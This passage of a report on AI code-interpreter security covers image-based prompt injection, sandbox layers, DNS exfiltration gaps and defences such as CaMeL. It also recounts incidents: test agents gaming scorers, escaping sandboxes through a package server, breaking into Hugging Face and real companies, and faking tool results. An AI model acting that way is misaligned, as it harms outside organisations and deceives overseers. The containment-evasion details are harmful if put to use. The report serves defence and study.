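The same gap could sometimes protect a user from an outsider. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained less to follow instructions in images, so they may treat text in a picture as information to report rather than a command. If so, training models to follow instructions in images more reliably could make prompt injection easier.

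### Tests that combine images with code execution

Few studies have tested this combination. Azulay and colleagues measured only written answers, and Wan and colleagues released tests for prompt injection through images but didn't run them. The benchmarks that ran harmful code (RedCode, CIRCLE and CIBER) used text requests.

The closest example is a demonstration by Chen and colleagues, who ran OpenClaw, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its default settings and connected it to a public chat channel. An image posted by a stranger made the agent overwrite one of its own trusted files, and the changed file later let the stranger run code on the owner's server. This shows that an attack can start with an image and end with running code, but one case can't establish a success rate. The owner had also let strangers send messages to an agent that could change its own instructions.

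Using image tools might make a model harder to misuse. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 202 harmful requests that combined an image with text. Before some requests, the model solved a harmless visual task with an image tool, sometimes by writing code. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate fell from 36.1% without the earlier task to 23.8% with it. Across the seven models, the relative reduction ranged from 17% to 52%.

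A similar earlier exchange in text had little effect on Qwen3-VL-235B, where success rates were 35.6% and 38.1%. The content of the returned image also mattered little, since the rate stayed at about 25% even when the researchers replaced it with noise. Tian and colleagues think calling the tool moves the model into an internal state in which it refuses more readily, and they found some support for this in Qwen3-VL-8B.

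The result doesn't show that an interpreter protects against malicious images. The tool processed a harmless picture before the attack, and a judge model assessed only the final written answer. In a prompt injection, the tool would process the malicious image, and cropping and enlarging it could reveal a tiny instruction that the model would otherwise miss. These studies didn't test that possibility.

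### Refusal training as a defence

Bhatt and colleagues recommend securing the sandbox first, then training models to refuse harmful code as an extra layer of protection. Wan and colleagues add that refusals can slow attackers down and alert security staff to an attack in progress. Some attacks, such as sending deceptive messages, don't require escaping the sandbox, so isolation alone may not stop them.

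Models can also refuse legitimate requests. Bhatt and colleagues tested models on legitimate security questions that sound suspicious. Several models refused fewer than 15%, but one version of Code Llama refused 70%. Filters can also block requests they should allow. In a separate test of requests for help with cyberattacks, the filter Llama Guard 3 halved the number of harmful answers from Llama 3 405B. It wrongly blocked 2% of borderline requests when it checked only the model's responses, and 10% when it also checked the requests.

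Azulay and colleagues found that a small text filter caught most of the harmful answers produced by their symbol attack, even though the request was in an image. With an interpreter, the filter would have to check each program before it runs, because checking the final answer would be too late. CIBER's results suggest that a filter based on forbidden commands would miss many harmful programs.

Refusal training is less suited to stopping outsiders. Users often want the model to delete a folder or send a file to another address, so it can't tell from the code alone whether to refuse. It also has to work out whether the instruction came from the user or from a document. Wan and colleagues tested Prompt Guard, a filter that looks for instructions planted in documents. It caught 71.4% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts.

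## What have models done with code that nobody asked for?

A model can also run harmful code without a malicious user or a planted instruction. When the permitted way to do a task is difficult or blocked, the model may write a program that gets the result another way. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems this way during tests.

### How training can reward cheating

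A model is reward hacking when it earns a reward in a way the task's designers didn't intend. Outcome-only reinforcement learning allows this because it scores the result and ignores the method. Suppose a fault in a task makes it impossible to solve properly, and a model attempts it eight times. Seven attempts follow the rules and fail. On the eighth, the model finds the file with the answer and copies it, and the scoring software marks it correct. Training then rewards only the copying, which makes the model more likely to do it again.

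OpenAI searched its old training records and found real cases, which it described in a technical report in August 2026. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that exposed the hidden library, copied the code into its answer and received the reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular update time, although the site had no function for setting one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time, and it received the reward because the training software scored the task as solved.

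The second kind of tampering became more common during one of the training runs for the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was milder, such as looking up an answer on a public website. OpenAI also notes that developers often want a model to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what counts as cheating.

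### A score that depends on how cheating counts

Cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that task length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

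METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it counts cheating attempts.

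| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Much of the cheating must have happened on long tasks, because excluding it left several of those tasks with no data. The 270-hour estimate is almost seven working weeks, far longer than any task in the test, and it counts tasks the model cheated on as solved. The 11.3-hour estimate may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly.

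METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to behave well, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

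### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they all installed software packages from the same internal server. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

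Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

They held these discussions on the package server, where they had found a way to leave messages. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

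The agents got onto the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. On July 11, they began running their own commands on the company's servers. By the time Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, they had run code on 41 of its production systems, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data.

The agents could have passed the test without attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's version of the test didn't check whether they had used the intended flaw to get it. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check this. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

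In its own report, OpenAI says instead that the agents were looking for solutions. The evidence can't fully settle this. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives often overlapped.

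### What the agents wrote about the attack

The instructions allowed the agents to use only the intended flaw, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In July, before Wijk and colleagues examined this reasoning, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have regarded their actions as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The written reasoning makes that seem less likely.

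A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried to.

Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples they found were small trials of a technique for fooling the scorer. An interpreter's log is therefore reliable only if the model can't interfere with the software that writes it. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the graders and monitors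 use a separate record.

The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers say that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse most of the transcripts, and found that it sometimes uncritically adopted the attacking agents' point of view.

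### Missed warnings

OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before July. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it couldn't open them without internet access. It kept looking for a solution and tried to break into the package server. By May 26, other agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity.

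On June 27, security staff responding to an alert found agents using the server as a message board during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the server, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on July 7. By the next day, agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

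Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and the next day connected it to the break-in. It then stopped the ExploitGym runs, and by July 25 it had halted all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and network restrictions. It has also extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious finding. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff would still have had to act on the alert, and in June those who investigated one let the test continue.

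### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional company's machines and find a flag. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

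Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company instead. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it recognised at some point that the system was real but carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. Claude uploaded a malicious package with that name to PyPI, as in slopsquatting. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Claude had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then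 persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

In the third incident, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all cyber tests the same day. By July 30 it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. Anthropic now plans to monitor its test transcripts continuously and check outside partners more strictly. It also thinks a prompt stating clearly which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the incidents.

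The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006 is far lower, but it covers only break-ins at real organisations, while an action can be unsanctioned without harming anyone outside the test.

### Faulty tests, missing safeguards or the models themselves?

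Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. This reasonably explains how the runs began, since Claude had been given false information about its surroundings. It explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued. Anthropic says the model assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but Anthropic's detailed description includes that reasoning for only two of the four runs.

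A faulty setup explains less of what happened at OpenAI than of what Claude did. Claude used an internet connection that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get around the restrictions. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But the agent with the spreadsheet tried to break into the server before the message board existed, while working on a task unrelated to hacking.

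There is better evidence that the missing safeguards mattered. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the rate by more than a factor of 100. An automatic reviewer that checks risky commands before they run also flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records tested. These results are preliminary, and the reduction may be the best case rather than the average. They also don't rule out a problem with the models, because a model that stays within its limits only when the prompt tells it to still has a tendency to exceed them.

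The strongest evidence for such a tendency comes from OpenAI's training records, which show that tampering and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during training. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on METR's coding tasks, so its behaviour wasn't limited to ExploitGym. These findings are consistent with a learned habit of using any method that gets the result, but they don't show that the models wanted to cause harm or had goals unrelated to their tasks. The evidence also comes mostly from OpenAI's analysis of its own models, because Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

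All three causes probably contributed to the Hugging Face attack: training encouraged the habit, impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to act on it, and weak safeguards let them reach other people's systems. If so, fixing the sandbox would solve only part of the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers hold a similar view and expect more such incidents if companies improve only their security controls. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last.

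### Why ordinary use is different

The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were more than half of the 1,200 that used the message board, but only a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so the attack doesn't show that more than half of all agents would join one. Those agents also had instructions to hack something, no filters to stop them and, in some cases, several days to keep trying. People who use a code interpreter in a commercial product rarely create such conditions.

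Even a very low rate can matter when millions of people use a product. If models broke the rules in 1% of test runs and safeguards made this a hundred times rarer, a million similar sessions would still produce about a hundred cases. The number in ordinary use could be much lower, because most everyday tasks give a model less reason to break the rules, but these reports don't measure it.

The incidents involved agents working on cyber tasks, and METR's test used coding tasks, so they also don't cover questions about images. A model that measures photographs could still learn to cheat if its training rewarded only correct answers.

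The spreadsheet task from May is the closest of these cases to everyday use. The agent should have reported that it couldn't open the files, but training that rewards only a completed spreadsheet gives a model no reason to report a failure.

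## How is model-written code contained, and how well does it work?

A host can't count on a model to refuse every harmful request, or to stay within its instructions when a task is difficult, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Containment therefore treats any program as potentially harmful and limits what it can reach.

When OpenAI's researchers tested Codex in 2021, they had to run many programs that nobody had read, so they ran them in a sandbox. The Codex paper treated programs of unknown intent as a security risk, as *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) recounts. The sandbox used gVisor, software that stands between a program and the host's operating system, and firewall rules blocked network connections that the experiment didn't need. Sandboxes today combine the same kinds of barrier, usually with a few more.

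### The layers and what each one stops

The simplest layer of containment limits how long a program may run and how much memory and disk space it may use. These limits stop endless loops and deliberate attempts to use up the host's resources. But they also stop legitimate analyses that are slow, and they don't protect data, because a program can copy a password in far less than a second.

A container gives a program its own set of files and its own list of running processes. If the program deletes everything it can find, it destroys only what is in the container. Containers also keep users apart if the host sets them up properly. Rabin and colleagues cite an earlier study of ChatGPT's sandbox in which code in one session could read files from another. They also cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges, which weakens isolation considerably.

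Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices. A flaw in the kernel or in the container software can therefore let a program escape the container. Rashidi describes one such flaw, Leaky Vessels, in widely used container software. It let a specially made container reach the host's files until the developers patched it.

One way to strengthen this barrier is to filter out dangerous requests to the kernel, as NVIDIA's sandbox software OpenShell does. gVisor goes further and handles most requests itself, so few reach the real kernel. Another option is a small virtual machine that gives each session its own kernel, so a program that breaks that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine.

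None of this controls what a program sends over the network. Network rules do that by blocking all connections or permitting only those on a list. Such rules are easy to get wrong. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the network filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allowed all outgoing traffic under a setting meant to block it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in November 2025.

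A list of permitted sites leaves openings even when it works as intended. Docker warns that its network filter checks which site a program contacts but not what it sends there. If the list includes a large site where anyone can post, an agent could use that site to move data out.

The last layer keeps passwords and access keys out of the sandbox, so that a program can't steal them. InfoQ (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code does this with GitHub, a site that stores code. The sandbox holds only a limited credential. When the agent tries to upload a change, a service outside the sandbox checks the request, for example that it affects only the agreed branch of the project. The service then adds the real credential and forwards the request. NVIDIA likewise keeps the real keys outside the sandbox and puts placeholders inside.

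This prevents an agent under an attacker's influence from taking the key, but it doesn't prevent every misuse. The agent can still ask the outside service for anything the rules allow, including a harmful change to the permitted branch.

Isolation adds some delay. Rashidi reports that IsolateGPT, a research system that separates an agent's components from each other, added less than 30% to the running time of most test requests. Another system, DeltaBox, saves and restores an agent's working state in a few milliseconds. The stronger barriers seem practical for a company that runs many sandboxes. They are less common on developers' own machines, where plain containers are faster and more compatible.

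### Current commercial practice

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that the largest hosts typically use small virtual machines or gVisor, while much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker containers. Someone who runs an agent at home may therefore have a weaker sandbox than a large provider's customer, even though their machine may hold more that needs protecting.

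OpenAI describes its code interpreter container as a fully sandboxed virtual machine. A developer gets 1 gigabyte of memory by default and can pay for 4, 16 or 64. The container has no outgoing network access unless an administrator lists permitted sites for the organisation and the developer also asks for access in the request.

Anthropic sets stricter network limits but longer time limits. Anthropic says its containers have no internet access, so Claude can use only the preinstalled libraries. When Claude's code calls other tools from inside the sandbox, each block of Python may run for up to 90 seconds. In August 2025, each container had 1 gigabyte of memory, 5 gigabytes of disk space and one processor, and it expired an hour after its creation. A year later, Anthropic kept containers for 30 days. The longer period is convenient for projects that last several weeks, but it also keeps users'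 files on the host for longer.

A sandbox protects only against code that runs inside it. Claude can run code in Anthropic's container, but developers can also give it a second tool that runs commands on their own computers. Anthropic warns that the model sometimes confuses the two environments. A command that would be harmless in the container could delete real files on a developer's machine.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a service for building agents called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. It runs each code interpreter in a small virtual machine and lets the customer choose one of three network settings. According to AWS's *Resource management*, public mode allows internet access, sandbox mode gives limited access to AWS services such as its file storage, and a third mode connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. AWS stopped describing sandbox mode as completely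 isolated after security researchers found that it wasn't.

### Three sandboxes with the same gap

Three well-known sandboxes blocked connections to outside websites but still allowed Domain Name System (DNS) lookups, which computers use to find the numeric address for a website's name. A lookup can be forwarded to a server run by the name's owner, so the request could carry information out of the sandbox and the reply could bring instructions in.

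In ChatGPT, the gap exposed users' messages, the contents of uploaded files and the model's own conclusions about them. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user uploaded laboratory results to a customised version of ChatGPT acting as a personal doctor and asked for help with them. The assistant gave an ordinary-looking assessment, while the patient's name and that assessment went to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't.

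An attacker first had to get a malicious prompt into the conversation, either by persuading the user to paste it or by building it into a customised assistant. People often copy prompts that promise better results, which makes this easier. The researchers could also run commands in the sandbox without the commands or their results passing through the chat's safety checks.

OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously, according to The Hacker News (2026).

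AWS took longer to fix the gap in AgentCore's sandbox mode, which BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, reported in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but withdrew it within weeks because of unspecified "other factors". In December it decided to correct its documentation instead of fixing the problem. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and AWS closed the gap on April 15.

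The permissions a customer had given the interpreter determined what an attacker could have taken. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, these included access to stored files, and the researchers extracted made-up customer records, keys and revenue figures. Customers who had used the default permissions in AWS's starter kit were at greater risk, because these let an interpreter read every storage folder and every stored secret in their account. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same gap. Neither group reports any misuse.

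AWS said that its services were working as expected, because programs in sandbox mode need DNS lookups to find AWS's file storage. It advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use the private network. In an April 26 test described on the blog haitmg.pl, sandbox mode was tighter, but the private network still let data out through DNS lookups unless the customer had added a separate DNS firewall.

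In Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox*, a security researcher describes asking Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions, after which an earlier message from the chat reached his server. He reported the gap in the sandbox on November 28, 2025, and confirmed on December 12 that Anthropic had closed it. Some months later he found that a newer version of the software had reopened it, and this time he could also run commands in the sandbox.

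Anthropic closed his second report, dated May 29, 2026, as a duplicate because another researcher had already reported the reopened gap and the company was working on it. Zenity Labs gives no date for a second fix and mentions no misuse.

### The assumption behind the gap

All three sandboxes relied on the assumption that a program can't send data to an outsider if it can't connect to an outside website. But the rules that blocked web traffic applied only after the lookup. A lookup seems like harmless preparation for a connection, and at AWS it was a necessary step.

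The other safeguards depended on the same assumption, that sandboxed code couldn't send data out, so they added less protection. ChatGPT normally shows the user a dialog before a customised assistant sends data to an outside service. Check Point Research explains that no dialog appeared because the model operated on this assumption and didn't identify the transfer. Unit 42 says that AWS customers who trusted the word "sandbox" often gave these interpreters powerful permissions that they would have refused to one with open internet access.

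Anthropic's case shows that a provider can fix a sandbox, have an outsider confirm the fix, and accidentally undo it a few months later, so sandboxes need to be tested more than once.

### Testing the sandbox instead of the model

*SandboxEval* tests the sandbox itself, whereas most of the security tests described so far check whether a model will write or run harmful code. Rabin and colleagues wrote its 51 small Python programs, each of which tries something a sandbox might need to prevent, such as listing the system's users or sending an email. A developer runs them inside the sandbox and sees which ones succeed.

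The researchers tried them on Dyff, an open-source platform for testing AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in a container as an ordinary user, with gVisor sandboxing, resource limits, read-only copies of the data and almost no network access.

| What the programs try | Number of tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read information about the system, folders and files | 19 | Mostly possible, but not for other users or their processes |
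| Change files and permissions | 17 | Writing possible only in two folders, for temporary files and process information |
| Contact the outside world | 8 | All blocked |
| Do serious damage, such as shutting down the system | 7 | All blocked |

Much of the readable information was harmless because it described only the container. The most useful discovery was a set of environment variables, which are settings that any program in the container can read. Some contained keys and network addresses, and the developers had to review whether the container needed them. A program could have read those keys even if every other layer of containment had worked perfectly.

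By contrast, when the same programs ran on a researcher's laptop with no sandbox, all eight attempts to contact the outside succeeded, as did the attempts to force a restart or shutdown. Rabin and colleagues report anecdotally that researchers under deadline pressure run model-written code this way.

One of the eight outside contacts is a domain-name lookup. The suite appeared in 2025, so a provider that ran it after every update would probably have noticed the gap and its return in Claude's sandbox.

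A good result is only limited evidence that a container is secure. To avoid damage, the researchers didn't carry out the riskiest actions, but checked permissions or tried a harmless substitute and inferred whether the actions would have worked. The programs also try only ordinary actions and don't search for unknown flaws in the kernel or the container software, as a skilled attacker would. When Marchand and colleagues added known weaknesses to containers, leading models found and exploited many of them.

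### Screening code before it runs

A host can also inspect each program or command and block any that look dangerous. OpenAI advises developers who let models run commands to use a sandbox, keep a log, and, where possible, allow or block specific commands.

Lists of forbidden commands protect poorly because a command usually has many equivalents and a list names only a few of them. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a research tool in which a language model suggests ways around such a list and a sandbox checks whether they work. In tests on 1,709 real lists from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of workaround. Harmful requests phrased in ordinary words were also effective against the filtered interpreter in CIBER.

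A list of permitted actions is harder to get around than a list of forbidden ones, because it blocks anything its author didn't think of. The Open Agent Passport similarly checks every tool call against a fixed policy before the call takes effect. Rashidi reports that a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. This result holds only if nobody has tampered with the checking software. It is also little evidence of how usable the system is, since a policy that blocked every call would also cut the rate to 0%.

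Arbitrary code is especially hard to screen this way. A policy can easily let an agent read a calendar but not send email, whereas a Python program can combine permitted operations in countless ways, and a policy that permits "run Python" already permits most of them. Screening therefore suits an agent with a few fixed tools better than a code interpreter, which has to be contained mainly by its sandbox.

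Some systems let the program run but make its effects reversible. Rashidi describes a sandbox that can undo each action as a unit. In its developers' tests, it caught every high-risk command and reversed every change they tried to undo. Such a sandbox can restore a folder that an agent deleted by mistake, but no sandbox can take back data that has already been sent outside it.

### Asking a person

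Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command or open a connection. NVIDIA's *Which Tool Lets Operators Control Which Network Endpoints* describes a system that shows a person the address and the program involved when an agent tries to contact an unlisted site. The agent has to wait until the person accepts or refuses. Unlike a fixed rule, a person can recognise when a task needs an unusual request.

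Approving each command takes the user's attention. If an agent runs 40 commands in an afternoon and the user spends 15 seconds on each, approval takes ten minutes and interrupts other work 40 times. Nearly all of the commands will be harmless, so people learn to accept them without reading, which security specialists call approval fatigue.

According to Rashidi, researchers who reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and having it stop constantly to ask for approval. The researchers propose collecting an agent's changes in a holding area, where the user can review or undo them together. Reports of misuse don't show how often approval prevented harm, and good measurements of that are scarce.

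A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts, because an action that can't affect anything outside the sandbox doesn't need approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use. Fewer prompts should make people read the remaining ones more carefully, though the 84% figure measures only convenience.

Approval also fails if it comes too late. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Rashidi confirmed two flaws, both since patched, that could take effect before the user answered. One could let the project's code run, and the other could send out data, including the user's Anthropic access keys.

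People are also poor at noticing when a harmless request is unnecessary. One study in Rashidi's survey found that agents took actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. A user may approve a sensible-looking command without asking whether the task requires it.

### Keeping untrusted data from steering the program

Screening and approval are meant to catch a bad action after a model has proposed it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich intended to prevent a document from influencing the choice of actions at all.

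Suppose a user asks an agent to find the address in Maria's latest email and send her a report. An ordinary agent reads the email and then decides what to do, so an instruction hidden in the email can change its plan. CaMeL divides the work:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task: get the email, extract the address, send the report.
2. A separate model reads the email and extracts the address. It can't call any tools.
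3. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before any action with outside effects, the interpreter checks a policy, such as whether this report may go to an address that came from an email.

A hidden instruction can't add a step, because the model that planned the steps never received it. It may still change a value, for instance by making the second model extract an attacker's address. The policy can catch this because the system records where the address came from.

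CaMeL's main advantage over refusal training is that its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that handle things like email and bank accounts, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force. An undefended agent completed 84%, so the loss is modest for an agent with access to a bank account.

The comparison omits some drawbacks. Somebody has to write the policies, and Rashidi observes that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumes an honest policy author and doesn't address mistakes in the policy. If a policy refers uncertain cases to the user, approval fatigue returns. CaMeL also doesn't prevent a malicious document from causing a false summary, because producing a summary requires no forbidden action.

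The design also suits a code interpreter less well than an email assistant. In the search for the yoga studio's advertising board, GPT-4.1 looked at each crop before it wrote the next program. If the photograph is untrusted, CaMeL would prevent the crops from influencing the code in this way. A developer could let the second model examine the crops and return only coordinates, but the planning model would have to work out the search in advance and would lose much of its freedom to change its method after a surprising result.

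### A task that needs one package

Suppose a user uploads a file of measurements from a scientific instrument and asks for an analysis. The interpreter has no library that can read the format, but the PyPI registry has a suitable package. The developer can set up the network in several ways.

| Network setting | Can the model install the package? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | The model may fail or write its own faulty reader |
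| Only the installer may contact the registry | Yes | The package itself may be harmful |
| Any program may contact the registry | Yes | The same, and other code can also use that connection |
| Open internet | Yes | Any program can send the measurements anywhere |

Blocking network access, as Anthropic's containers do, keeps the measurements safest but makes the task least likely to succeed. The model might work out the file format and write its own reader, but it could misread a number type, and the user would get wrong values with no error message. The user could also convert the file first, which takes time and may require software they don't have.

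An open connection solves the problem immediately but removes the most important barrier against prompt injection. If the file contains a hidden instruction and the model follows it, the program can send the measurements to a stranger.

OpenAI's containers can limit network access to a list of permitted sites that includes the package registry. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces per-binary network access* describes a narrower rule in its OpenShell software, which permits a connection only when both the program and the destination match. Such a rule can let the package installer reach the registry while blocking the analysis code from it. Somebody has to write and maintain these rules, and each new tool may need another one.

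Limiting the connection to the registry doesn't protect against slopsquatting or other harmful packages. Agents can also escape through a trusted connection to a package source, as OpenAI's did in July. Preinstalled packages carry some risk too, because an attacker might compromise one of them. BeyondTrust counts more than 270 third-party packages in AgentCore's interpreter.

The developer can reduce the conflict by opening the connection to install the package in an empty sandbox, then closing it before loading the measurements. This takes a little longer and works only if somebody knows in advance which package the task needs. A model often discovers this halfway through. A harmful package could still falsify the analysis, but it couldn't send the measurements out, as long as closing the connection also stops domain-name lookups.
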